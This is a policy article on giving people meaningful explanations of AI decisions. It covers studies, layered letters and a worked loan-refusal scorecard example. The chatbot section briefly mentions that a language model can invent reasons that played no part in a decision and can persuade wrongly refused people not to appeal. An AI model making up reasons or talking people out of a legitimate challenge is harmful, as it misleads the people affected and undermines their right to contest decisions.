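The explanation that people rate as fairest may not help them most. Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people and found that some readily accepted a refusal once they saw what the applicant could have done differently. These participants might have accepted a refusal just as readily if it had been based on wrong data. The researchers warn about explanations that exploit people's biases to make a decision seem fairer.

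*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) confirms that people want more than reasons. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a realistic letter from their city's housing department, with their own name and address on it. The letter accused them of an illegal holiday rental, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and mentioned that the department used AI. They then saw an information sheet about the system, based on one that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use.

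Participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and act on it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials and outsiders, get help challenging it, and know who was responsible for what. This suggests that explanations of who is responsible should rank higher than they did in the adoption votes, at least when the decision accuses someone. It also suggests that these explanations should cover more than names, since a link to an independent adviser may be more useful than the name of the head of enforcement.

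Other researchers have started designing for those advisers. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) describes an interface, developed with social counsellors, for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that public services ask applicants whether they want someone to help them, instead of just listing contact details. It also suggests that explanations show which information needs more context for an appeal. An organisation whose recipients often rely on advisers should therefore also find out what the advisers need.

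### How far this evidence supports a ranking

The samples are small, and some are unusual. Thirteen of the 21 people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, engineering or law. The 19 people in Binns's interviews had an average age of 29 and came from an affluent university city. The juries matched the population better, but most jurors answered an advert on a job website.

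Small samples are good for discovering common questions. If one in ten recipients would ask a particular question, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 randomly chosen interviewees will raise it, and an 8% chance with 24. Samples of this size are too small to determine whether 40% or 60% of recipients want to know about data.

Three large surveys measured public attitudes to AI, but none shows which explanation people want. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The innovation charity Nesta found that 45% of the public named accuracy problems as their biggest concern about AI. TechRound, a news site, reports a poll in which 91% said that AI systems must treat people fairly. Someone who worries about accuracy may simply want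 the organisation to fix the system, and almost everyone will agree that fairness matters if they don't have to give anything up for it.

All the studies that asked about decisions used imaginary ones, and even the landlords knew that the letter wasn't real. People who face an actual penalty may read more carefully, or may be too upset to read at all.

People may also ask for explanations they don't use. Binns and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which readers asked for explanations but opened no more articles when they got them. This is only loosely comparable to a loan refusal, where an explanation can help someone contest the decision without changing how many pages they open. Some of Schmude and colleagues' participants said they probably wouldn't care about a system even if an organisation used it on them. But people may ignore an explanation until something goes wrong.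 One juror thought explaining a kidney decision would matter only if a case led to an enquiry.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates people who think a decision is correct and want a different result next time from people who think it is wrong and want it reversed. A counterfactual explanation suits the first group, while the second needs evidence against the decision. But people may not know which group they belong to until they have seen the data, so a refusal letter should show enough of it for them to notice a mistake, even if most applicants say they only want to know how to improve.

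Accepted people are harder to learn about because they rarely complain. None of these studies compared what accepted and refused people wanted to know about the same decision. An applicant who gets a loan at 19% interest might well ask why the rate wasn't 9%. Another, approved because the bank mistook someone else's income for hers, needs to know that before she borrows too much. Most people probably need less explanation after good news, but a team should check this for its own system.

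The evidence is most useful for finding gaps and questioning surprising choices. A hospital that explains its model's reasoning at length but leaves out how reliable the model is, or an employer that gives rejected applicants no reasons, should be able to explain why its case differs from those in the studies. The studies can't show that a team that ranked data third and fairness fourth should have reversed them.

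### Gathering evidence cheaply

A team's own research can be small and still be more relevant than any of this. The two juries cost £18,900 in payments and expenses for the jurors alone. Yurrita and colleagues paid their 21 participants €525 in total, and Schmude and colleagues paid their 24 participants €288. Staff time costs more than that, but a team could do the following in two or three weeks:

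1. **Start with decisions that staff have reversed.** Take the last 30 and note which piece of information exposed each mistake. This shows what people used, not what they say they want. It misses the errors that nobody noticed, so it can't be the only source.
2. **Interview 12 to 20 people with a realistic letter.** Give some a refusal, some an acceptance and some a refusal that contains a factual error. Tell them beforehand that the letter is fictional.
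3. **Let them ask questions before showing them any list.** Then show them the six explanation types and record the new questions separately. For each question, ask what they would do with the answer.
4. **Count people, not questions.** One curious person can ask ten questions about the algorithm.
5. **Show each person one draft.** To compare two letters, give them to different people at random. Whether people understand the final version needs a separate test.
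6. **Keep watching after launch.** Record which parts of the explanation people open and what they still phone to ask. Don't delete the appeals page because few people visit it.

An AI interviewer could make the interviews cheaper and reach a few hundred customers in a weekend. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) used one that asked set opening questions and followed up until it reached a time limit or a third exchange. But people who have just had trouble with an automated system may not want to discuss it with another one, so a team should also offer a human interviewer.

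Who the team asks matters more than how many people it asks. The team should include people the system accepted, people it refused, people it got wrong and some who gave up partway through applying. Customers who complained are easy to find, but relying on them leaves out people who don't know how to complain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) lists people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people as under-represented in survey research. An online questionnaire will miss many people with low digital skills, so the team should also use the phone, paper and visits. It should pay participants and provide interpreters.

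It should also talk to two or three advisers from a debt charity, a patients' group or a union, depending on the decision. An adviser who has seen 200 refusal letters can often say in ten minutes what is missing from them. But advisers mostly meet people whose problems were bad enough that they sought help, so talking to advisers can't replace talking to the recipients.

If the budget covers only five interviews, the team should interview the people whom a wrong decision would hurt most. Five interviews can't show what most recipients want, but they may reveal a question nobody on the team had thought of.

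## Giving enough information without giving too much

A team that asks people what they want to know usually collects more questions than it can answer in a message short enough that people will read it. Each type of explanation may help someone, but it also makes the message longer, so people may miss the reason for the decision or the deadline for appealing.

Suppose a council gives people who live alone a 25% discount on their council tax. Its AI system stops a woman's discount because a credit agency's records list a second adult at her address. The adult is her son, who moved out last year. If the council sends her four pages about its data, its supplier and its fairness checks, she may give up before she reaches the credit record on page three or the deadline on page four.

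### Telling people everything, or only what they will read

Some people think an organisation should hand over everything that bears on a person's rights. The council can't know which fact the woman needs, because only she knows that her son has left. The council's own interests could also influence what it leaves out. And a debt adviser or a judge might study a page that she skipped.

People often say they like full explanations, as Ahn and Alikhani's participants generally did. But when they explained their rankings in their own words, they used "easy" 126 times and "detailed" only 34 times. They also had all six versions of the explanation in front of them and were paid to compare them, so the ratings can't show how many people would finish a long explanation at home.

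The argument against giving more information is that people learn nothing from disclosures they don't read. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website an average person visits would take about 244 hours a year. It also cites a study in which 74% of people skipped the policy and the rest spent less than 90 seconds on documents that needed about half an hour. Long explanations can even do harm, because a council can claim it informed someone by pointing to text on page three that she never read.

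Both views can be right. The woman should be able to get all the information relevant to her case and to act without reading all of it. The council can write a full explanation and show her the most important part first, but it then needs to know how much she is likely to miss.

### How few people open a link

In *Bolder is Better*, Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021) asked members of a German online panel for feedback on a fictional new fitness app. Their real aim was to find out whether people noticed how the app used their data. They wrote privacy notices of under 60 words and randomly varied where people could find them. Some people saw no notice. The 2,274 participants then answered eight questions about the app's use of data.

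| Where the notice was | Correct answers out of eight, beyond what people could guess |
|---|---|
| On a screen of its own | 2.24 |
| Split among the screens about the app's features | 1.10 |
| Behind a link | 0.09 |

Only 16 of the 652 people in the link group (2.5%) opened the notice. In earlier experiments that Ebert and colleagues cite, the share ranged from 0% (of 120 people) to 26%.

People spent 8 to 11 seconds on a notice that had its own screen, long enough to read most of it, but only two or three seconds on a notice that appeared next to the feature it described. The researchers had expected people to remember a notice best when it appeared next to the feature.

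These experiments didn't test people who had just lost money, who have more reason to click than people trying out an app. The results apply best to process-based explanations, which people usually see before anything has gone wrong. But even if refused applicants were ten times as likely to open a link, three-quarters of them still wouldn't open it.

### Whether extra help improves understanding

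Showing people the full text doesn't solve the problem. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent had to scroll through the same privacy policy, in one of six layouts, and then answer six questions without looking back. They passed if they got at least five right.

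| Layout | Passed first time | Called the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | 17% |
| Highlighted text | 19% | 19% |
| Highlighted text with plain-language notes | 21% | 41% |
| Highlighted text in timed sections | 31% | 25% |
| Highlighted text in timed sections, with notes | 15% | 44% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide recap | 42% | 31% |

Half of the parents who were shown plain text spent ten seconds or less on it. That is enough time to read about 45 words at the reading speed Ebert and colleagues assumed.

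The parents who got the most help while reading did worst, and those who saw a simple recap did best. Only the difference between these two layouts remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that slides beat plain text or that notes do harm. The recap also repeated the main points, which may have helped as much as the slides did. The burden figures aren't fully comparable, because parents in the three layouts with notes or slides had to read again and retake the quiz if they failed.

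Those second attempts suggest that detail is more useful on rereading. Among parents who had failed, 34% passed after rereading the timed sections with notes, compared with 18% for the other layout with notes and 21% for the slides. The researchers treat these figures as descriptive, but notes are plausibly more useful to people who know which questions they got wrong. Similarly, a refused applicant with a particular question may welcome a detailed page that would have put her off an hour earlier.

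People's own reports are a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. Overall, 85% of the parents said they understood the terms. In the three layouts where anyone could consent, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz consented, almost the same share as among those who passed. A council will therefore learn very little about whether people understood an explanation by counting how many tick "I have read this".

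Cutting the text probably helps more than decorating it. Ebert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered more from a policy of about 300 words than from one of about 2,000. But a short text can still be hard to follow. In Ma and colleagues' study, 12% of parents with only a high school education passed on their first attempt, compared with 32% of those with a graduate degree. These groups are small, but a team that tests its wording only on colleagues with degrees will probably overestimate how much people understand.

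### Too much detail for the people using the system

Staff who use an AI system have to read its explanations as part of their job, but too much detail can distract them from noticing a mistake in the case.

The best-known evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone could see the same facts about each flat.

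People who saw how a simple model worked were better at guessing what it would predict, but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake. For a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, the model's price was much too high, and people who could see how it worked stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers tested a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings did worse again when there was no warning, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups when there was one.

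Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, but the amount of information can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared even when the model used only two facts. Perhaps the model's workings drew people's attention away from the flat. In either case, a council could ask its reviewers to look at the evidence before seeing the system's result, warn them about unusual cases, and show the model's workings only when they click to see them.

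The participants were members of the public playing the part of a professional, so the results may not apply to experienced staff. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compares giving no explanation with giving increasingly detailed ones in breast cancer care. Short, visually clear explanations that kept to relevant information showed the most promise for reducing mental effort, while overly detailed ones could add to it. Other researchers have found that explanations made no difference to mental effort, so a hospital should test its own explanations.

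These results are a poor reason to give recipients less information. Staff checking their fiftieth flat or scan of the day can easily overlook an odd detail, but the woman who lost her discount has only one case to think about and knows it better than anyone at the council. She needs to see the fact that is wrong, and she could easily miss it if the explanation also describes how the model works.

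### Layering the explanation

The ICO recommends a layered explanation to avoid overloading people. For websites, its *Task 6* recommends tabs, expanding sections or links to a second and perhaps a third layer. On paper, an organisation can put the first layer on the front page. Layering fits the legal requirement for concise and intelligible information, but the advice on layering doesn't list any facts that must be in the first layer.

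Guidance on privacy notices is firmer. In *What methods can we use to provide privacy information?*, the ICO gives organisations some discretion over what goes in each layer, but the top layer should always warn people of any uses of their data that are unexpected or objectionable, or that "significantly affect them". Similarly, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody, EU regulators want the first layer always to include the processing that affects people most, a position set out in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017).

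A message about an AI decision should meet that standard and also give the person what they need to respond. An organisation should never move these facts out of the first layer:

- the decision, and the fact that an AI system made it or helped to make it;
- the main reason in this person's case;
- the data behind that reason, and who supplied it;
- what will happen to the person, and when;
- how to challenge the decision, by what date, and how to reach a human being;
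- anything else that the person would probably not expect or would object to.

The organisation can usually move the full list of factors, the test methods, the training data and the details of its governance. To build the layers, a team could:

1. Write the full explanation first, so that nobody leaves out an awkward fact to save space.
2. Copy the facts listed above onto one page or screen.
3. Group everything else under the questions people ask. "Why do you think someone lives with me?" is a better heading than "Rationale".
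4. Put a short answer beside each link. People who read "How often is this check wrong? About one time in 12" have learned something even if they don't click.
5. Offer the whole explanation as a single document that people can print or give to an adviser.

A third layer is useful for technical reports auditors need. The council shouldn't put anything about the woman's own case there, because some readers will give up at every extra step.

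### Giving each part at the right time

A team can also shorten a message by giving people some of the information earlier. The ICO advises organisations to provide process-based explanations before a decision. Organisations can also say in advance who will be responsible, what data about the person the system will use and how the result might affect them. They usually have to wait until after the decision to explain the reasons for it, whether the person was treated fairly and how well the system performed in their case.

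The ICO recommends giving people too much information in advance. Its checklist has organisations confirm that they have provided process-based and relevant outcome-based explanations for every explanation type before the decision. The ICO also suggests publishing answers to seven general questions, starting with "What is AI?" Some residents might find that page interesting, but the council shouldn't make applicants go through it to reach the form.

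People can also forget what they are told in advance. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 people heard an explanation of an employment algorithm and then did tasks in the same session, without being able to look back at the explanation. Forgetting was a problem throughout the group. Someone who learned about a credit check when she applied for a discount is unlikely to remember it two years later.

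The council could therefore divide the information like this:

1. **On the application form**, show one sentence beside the address box: "Every year we check this address against credit agency records." The ICO calls this a just-in-time notice. Link it to a page about how the council tests and supervises the system.
2. **With the decision**, give the facts that belong in the first layer. Repeat anything from the form that the person needs now, including the use of credit records.
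3. **One step away from the decision**, say how the system treated people with similar records and whether it was working normally.
4. **A week before the deadline**, remind anyone who hasn't replied. The reminder needs only the reason, the date and the phone number.

The ICO recommends using the same channel for the advance explanation and the decision, so that people can find everything in one place. This is sensible as long as people can access it. Someone who has lost the password to an online account, for example, cannot read a message sent there.

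### Talking to a person

The ICO describes an explanation as the start of a conversation. People should be able to talk to "a competent human being" to clarify the explanation or contest the decision. This reduces overload, because the organisation doesn't have to answer every possible question in writing.

Schmude and colleagues' study gives some support for this. Ten people read written comments on a flow chart of the algorithm, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten clicked through an interactive version. The readers had more trouble understanding the algorithm than the other two groups did. One of them, a car mechanic, said he found it easier when someone explained things, because he could ask questions until he understood. Of the 20 people in the other groups, only one would have preferred text.

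The format had only a limited effect on the kinds of understanding people showed, and the groups differed in makeup. For example, the text group included none of the people listed as looking for work. The study is better evidence that many people like to ask questions than that they learn more by doing so.

An untrained call handler who reads the letter aloud adds nothing. To be useful, the person who answers should:

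- see the records that the system used in this case;
- know the common ways in which the system goes wrong;
- be able to correct the decision or pass it straight to someone who can;
- ask what the caller wants to know before explaining anything.

Asking a question should also be separate from making an appeal. Someone who only wants to know what "credit record" means shouldn't have to fill in an objection form. If she waits two weeks for the answer, the council should extend her appeal deadline by two weeks, because she could otherwise lose her right to appeal while waiting.

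### Explanations from a chatbot

A chatbot based on a large language model could have this conversation at any hour and in many languages. It could answer a person's question without making them read three more pages. Recent trials have had discouraging results, although they tested people using AI advice to make decisions rather than people receiving a decision.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people act as loan officers. For each of ten applicants, they made a decision, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their minds. The advice was right 70% of the time. The study varied how people could explore the reasons for the advice. The last column of the table covers cases where a person decided correctly before the AI system gave the wrong advice.

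| How people got explanations | Average time | Correct final decisions | Kept their correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only the advice | 22 minutes | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 65% | 29% |
| Chat with a fixed menu | 52 minutes | 67% | 23% |
| Menu chat that also took up people's own reasons | 45 minutes | 64% | 26% |
| Free chat with a language model | 62 minutes | 63% | 11% |

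The differences in correct decisions were too small to be reliable. But people given any kind of explanation were less likely to stand by a correct decision than people given none, and those who chatted with the language model abandoned correct decisions more often than those who used the dashboard. The chat users were also worse at identifying the facts that mattered most to the system. According to the abstract, chat can improve understanding, but the main tests did not support this.

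In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 working professionals to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model. One group could chat with a language model, and the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups could see charts of how the flawed model worked, and both predicted better than it did. The chat group then answered 50% of the questions about the flawed model correctly, compared with 47% for the other group, and found 34% of its weak spots, compared with 31%.

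A sample of 42 is too small to rule out a useful difference between the two kinds of help. Participants also made little use of the help, and there was no group without it, so the trial can't show whether either kind was worth having. For an organisation on a tight budget, a good list of questions and answers still looks like the safer choice.

He et al. used GPT-4, and current language models would probably give better answers. Better answers might make the problem worse if people find a fluent explanation convincing whether or not the decision is right. Someone who has wrongly lost a discount could be convinced by a pleasant chat that the council was correct, and not appeal.

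With chat, people don't have to search through pages, but they have to know what to ask, so two people with the same problem may learn different facts. A language model can also make up reasons that played no part in the decision.

A council that wants a chatbot should use it to help people explore the second layer. Everyone should receive the same written first layer before any chat begins. The chatbot should draw its answers from the record of the decision and show the relevant passage, and it should offer to connect people with a human being whenever they dispute a fact. It can't replace the competent human being that the ICO's advice calls for.

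Recipients can also paste a long explanation into their own chatbot and ask what it means for them. This makes a complete second layer more useful than when the ICO wrote its guidance in 2020, because someone who would never read ten pages may now get an answer from them. The organisation can't check the chatbot's answers, which is another reason to state plainly at the front why the decision was made and what the deadline is.

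### Burying bad news in the second layer

The main objection to layering is that an organisation can hide unwelcome facts in the later layers, knowing that few people will click through to them. The organisation can still truthfully say that it disclosed everything.

Ebert and colleagues' experiment shows why it is tempting to put privacy notices behind a link. When people saw on a separate screen that a fitness app shared their location with advertisers and kept recording after they closed it, their average trust in the app fell by 1.33 points on a six-point scale. When the notices were behind a link, trust was about the same as when there were none. People who saw no notice also assumed harmless practices more often than intrusive ones, with guesses that matched the harmless practices in an average of 2.8 of eight questions and the intrusive ones in 1.35.

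Brackin found a similar pattern in real privacy policies. In an audit of 123 major companies, 77 appeared to describe some practices clearly only in sections for people in particular places, such as California, and vaguely or not at all elsewhere. By a stricter count, 54 did. Brackin picked the companies deliberately and didn't test whether readers skip those sections, so the audit doesn't show how many people missed the information. Brackin also cites research from 2009 in which layered notices hid information from people who couldn't find it in the summary.

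Defenders of layering can reply that readers miss things just as easily in a single long text. The parents in Ma and colleagues' study had the whole policy in front of them, and most still failed the quiz. This is a good reason not to return to the four-page letter, but it doesn't justify putting a damaging fact behind a link.

Brackin's remedy is to put every fact about what a company does in the main text and leave only procedures, such as how to opt out, in the regional sections. An organisation explaining AI decisions should also put every fact about what it does in the main text. Procedures that differ from place to place can go in separate sections, but the procedure for challenging a decision belongs in the main text because it applies to everyone who receives one. If the council moved its appeal deadline to a side page, people could miss it and lose money.

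The guidance on unexpected and objectionable uses is a stronger answer, but the organisation decides what people would object to. A team can check its judgement by showing a few recipients the first layer, asking what they would do next, and then showing them the second layer. If any information in the second layer changes their answer, that information belongs in the first. Someone who isn't responsible for the system's reputation should run this test.

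### A rule for the first layer

The writer should assume that the person will read nothing else:

**Put a fact in the first layer if not knowing it could cost the person money, time, a right or the chance to spot a mistake. Put everything else one step away.**

To apply the rule, the writer asks what the person could lose by missing each sentence of the full explanation. "Our supplier is based in Leeds" can move elsewhere, but "We used records from a credit agency" has to stay because the records may be wrong. If the result is too long, the writer should shorten the sentences before removing any facts.

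One or two reasons are usually enough, and even US credit notices normally give no more than four. But if the organisation would have made the same decision for another reason, it should say so. Otherwise the person may spend months fixing one problem and then get the same decision.

No experiment has established the right length. Ebert and colleagues' participants read most of a notice of about 55 words when it had its own screen, although they had little reason to care about it. Someone who has lost a discount will probably read 100 words. The council's message could be:

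> We have stopped your 25% council tax discount from 1 March, so you will pay £38 more a month. Our computer system found a second adult at your address in records from the credit agency Northway. No member of staff has checked this yet, and about one in 12 of these matches is wrong. If you live alone, tell us by 28 March. We will restore your discount while someone checks. Call 01632 960123 to object or ask a question. See the record we used and how we test the system.

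The error rate is in the message because it gives the woman a reason to question the match. Fairness check results can usually go behind the link. But if the council knew that the system was wrong much more often about people whose adult children had recently moved out, this would belong in the message too.

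## Worked example: a refused loan

This case is fictional, but the laws and guidance are real. Nadia asks a UK online lender for £3,000 to pay the deposit and first month's rent on a flat, which the landlord will hold for a week. The lender's system refuses her within a minute, and no member of staff sees the application first.

The lender uses a *scorecard*, which is a list of facts with points attached. Everyone starts at 640, each fact adds or takes away points, and the lender approves applications that score at least 600.

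| Fact | Nadia's record | Points | Her score without this penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | £1,700 on a card with a £2,000 limit (85%) | −34 | 605, approved |
| Missed payments | One, in August | −21 | 592, refused |
| Length of credit history | Eight months | −14 | 585, refused |
| Recent credit searches | Six | −8 | 579, refused |
| Income | £26,000 a year | +6 | |
| Employment | Same employer for two years | +2 | |

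The penalties come to 77 points and the gains to 8, so she scores 571 and misses the cutoff by 29. She passed the lender's separate identity and affordability checks, so only the score stopped her from getting the loan.

### Ranking the reasons

Ranking the reasons by points lost treats zero points as normal, so the order depends on where the scorecard's designers happened to put zero. On their scorecard, the card balance comes first, followed by the missed payment, the short history and the searches. They could instead have started everyone at 606 and given 34 points for a low card balance. Every applicant would have got the same score, but Nadia would have lost no points for her card balance, and the missed payment would have come first.

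The lender therefore needs a baseline, meaning the people it compares her with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, describes two in its official commentary on credit notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the facts on which the applicant fell furthest behind. With invented averages, Nadia's results look like this:

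| Fact | Nadia | Average of people who just passed | How far behind she is | Average of all applicants | How far behind she is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | −34 | −10 | 24 | −8 | 26 |
| Missed payments | −21 | −16 | 5 | −4 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | −14 | −3 | 11 | −4 | 10 |
| Recent credit searches | −8 | −6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Income | +6 | −2 | 8 ahead | +12 | 6 |
| Employment | +2 | −1 | 3 ahead | +2 | 0 |
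| Total score | 571 | 602 | 31 | 635 | 64 |

Her card balance is the top reason for the refusal on both baselines. When she is compared with people who barely passed, her short history ranks above her missed payment, because many of those people had missed payments too. When she is compared with everyone, her income is the fourth reason, even though it added six points to her score.

The lender should choose one baseline in advance and use it for everyone. Otherwise, staff could pick whichever baseline produces the least awkward list. People who just passed are the better baseline here, because Nadia wants to know what separated her from someone who got the loan.

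Many scoring systems then attach a *reason code*, a number linked to a stock phrase, to each fact. The lender prints the phrases for the highest-ranked facts. Reason codes cost lenders little and are consistent, but the phrases can be too broad. "Credit history" could cover Nadia's missed payment, her eight months of borrowing and her six searches. If she saw only that phrase, she couldn't tell that one of those facts was wrong.

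### What would have changed the decision

To find counterfactual explanations on a scorecard, the lender can hold everything else fixed and look for penalties that add up to at least 29 points. Nadia could have got the loan without any one of these:

- the card balance penalty (34 points);
- the penalties for the missed payment and the short history (35 points);
- the penalties for the missed payment and the searches (29 points), which would have brought her to exactly 600.

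Normally the lender should tell Nadia about the card balance, since it is the only one of these facts she might be able to change within weeks. It also has to say how far the balance must fall, or she might pay off too little and be refused again. Suppose the scorecard takes off 34 points for balances of 75% of the limit or more, 22 points from 50%, 10 points from 30%, and nothing below that. If she paid off £800, her balance would be 45% of her limit and her score 595, which would still be too low. She needs a balance below £600, so she has to pay off just over £1,100.

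Suppose the missed payment on Nadia's record was someone else's. Correcting it would bring her only to 592, but she would then need just eight more points, and she could get 12 by bringing her card balance below £1,500. She would have to pay off just over £200 instead of £1,100. A lender that told her only about the card balance could leave her trying to find £900 more than she needs.

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead Nadia, because some facts change together. The lender searched her credit record when she applied, so if she applies again next month she will have seven recent searches. Suppose the penalty for seven is 14 points instead of 8. She could pay off the £1,100, as the lender suggested, and still be refused with a score of 599. To prevent this, the lender should ignore its own earlier search when she reapplies. Borrowing the £1,100 elsewhere could also add a search, and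 would leave her with a new debt.

Waiting also changes several facts at once. In six months, Nadia's history will be longer and some of her searches may no longer count. Even if the penalties for both disappeared, her score would reach only 593, so she would also need a lower balance or a corrected record.

The advice may no longer hold if the lender changes its model. If the lender raised its pass mark to 610 in February, a score of 605 would no longer be enough. The lender could promise to honour the £600 figure for three months so that Nadia can plan. Otherwise, it should warn her that the rules may change.

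Counterfactuals also depend on a baseline. "You would have got the loan if your card use had been typical" leaves unclear whose card use counts as typical. People who just passed lost an average of 10 points for their balances, and with the same penalty Nadia would have scored 595. Stating an amount in pounds avoids the problem.

Good counterfactuals are much harder to find for complex models. On this scorecard, the missed payment always takes 21 points off the score. In a model where its effect depends on the person's age, income and other debts, thousands of combinations of changes may lead to approval, including useless ones such as being three years older. The lender has to decide which changes are realistic, and should record how it decided.

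### Ranking the six types for Nadia

The decision in one sentence is that a system refuses a personal loan within a minute, using the application and a credit agency's records, and nobody checks it first. Nadia can act on the answers to four questions this week: what counted most, whether the records are right, who can look again, and whether to try another lender. Losing the flat would be serious and hard to reverse, so she needs specific figures. The lender could rank the types like this:

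1. **Rationale.** She can't pay down the card or dispute the missed payment unless she knows that they counted.
2. **Data.** Only she can tell whether the agency's records are really about her.
3. **Responsibility.** She needs a person to review the refusal before the landlord lets the flat to someone else.
4. **Impact.** She has to decide whether another application would do more harm than good.
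5. **Safety and performance.** Test results could give her a reason to doubt the refusal, but she has more specific reasons to check first.
6. **Fairness.** The lender's latest checks found no sign that it held any group to a stricter standard. If next year's checks find one, this type moves up.

Article 22C requires the rationale explanation, the impact explanation and part of the responsibility explanation here. The data explanation still ranks above two of these because a mistake in the records would undermine the reasons for the refusal.

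### The first layer

The lender's message is under 150 words:

> We have refused your application for a £3,000 loan. Our computer system gave it 571 points, and you needed 600. No member of staff has checked the decision yet. The main reason is your credit card balance, which is 85% of your limit. A missed payment in August, your eight-month credit history and six recent credit searches also counted against you. These facts came from the credit agency Northway. If any of them is wrong, or there is something else we should know, you can call 01632 960145 and a person will review the decision within three working days. There is no deadline for calling. You would have got the loan if your card balance had been below £600 and everything else had been the same, but our rules may change before you reapply. Other lenders can see our credit search but not this refusal. You can also see your full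 score, the record we used and how we test the system.

The score and the pass mark show Nadia that she was fairly close to passing. The message names all four penalties but ranks only the card balance, because the order of the others depends on the baseline. It gives the month of the missed payment so she can check it against her bank statements. The ICO points out in its draft guidance that good information at the start makes people's challenges more relevant. Nadia is more likely to call about a particular payment if she knows which one the lender means.

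Nadia has only a week to secure the flat, so the lender promises a review within three working days. The message also includes the sentence about other lenders because, with so little time, she will probably be tempted to apply to several of them that evening, and each full credit check may add another search to her record.

The sentence about the £600 balance is the riskiest in the message, because she could read it as a promise. The ICO tells organisations to assess whether their information might confuse people. The lender should ask a few customers what they think would happen if they paid off the card and applied again.

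The message leaves out income and employment because they helped her. It also leaves out the supplier's name and the training data, which she is unlikely to need this week. It gives no error rate because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The council's letter about the single-person discount could give one because a council can check whether a second adult lives at an address. The lender can still count the refusals its staff reversed after a review. If they reversed one in five, the message should include that figure, because it would give her a good reason to call.

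### The second layer

Nadia can open any of these sections, or print all of them for an adviser:

1. **How did you score me?** The table of her six facts and points, with the next threshold for each one.
2. **What would have changed the decision?** The three counterfactuals, what happens if she corrects the missed payment, and the date of the scoring rules.
3. **What records did you use?** The agency's entries, the period they cover, and how to correct them with the agency and the lender.
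4. **What happens if I ask for a review?** Who does it, what evidence helps, and whether the reviewer can consider personal circumstances.
5. **How well does the system work?** How many approved borrowers with scores just above 600 failed to repay, and how many refusals staff reversed.
6. **Do you treat people equally?** Comparisons between groups.
7. **Who built and runs the system?** The supplier, the responsible team, and the loans used for training.

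An approval-rate comparison belongs in the sixth section. Suppose the lender approved 61% of men and 58% of women last year. Nadia can't tell from these rates whether the lender was right to refuse her. The gap could come from real differences in applicants' finances or from an unfair scorecard, and equal rates wouldn't prove that the scorecard was fair.

The lender should therefore also publish how often men and women who scored just above 600 failed to repay. If the women repaid noticeably more often, the lender was probably holding them to a stricter standard. It should make the same comparison for people with short credit histories, who include many young people and recent immigrants.

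Facts that look neutral need checking too. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned in November that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Nadia gained two points for steady employment, but people who have taken time off to care for children may not get those points.

If the lender knew that its system often underrated people like Nadia, it would have to move the comparison to the first layer. For example, it might write, "Our system often scores people too low in their first year of borrowing, so we recommend asking for a review."

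### What a US lender would have to tell her

In the US, a lender's duty to explain a refusal comes mainly from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Its reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it isn't enough to cite "internal standards or policies" or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The first two sentences of Nadia's message would therefore not meet the US requirement on their own.

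In its commentary, the CFPB sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so the lender could list all of Nadia's penalties. The lender must include any fact that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of someone's car.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a fact counted against Nadia. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". A lawful list of reasons for her could therefore be "card balances, missed payment, length of credit history, recent credit searches". She might guess that her card balance was too high, but she wouldn't learn by how much, or how much this mattered compared with the other three facts.

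The lender can also send a notice without reasons, as long as it tells her she has a right to receive them. An applicant who doesn't ask may never find out why the lender refused her.

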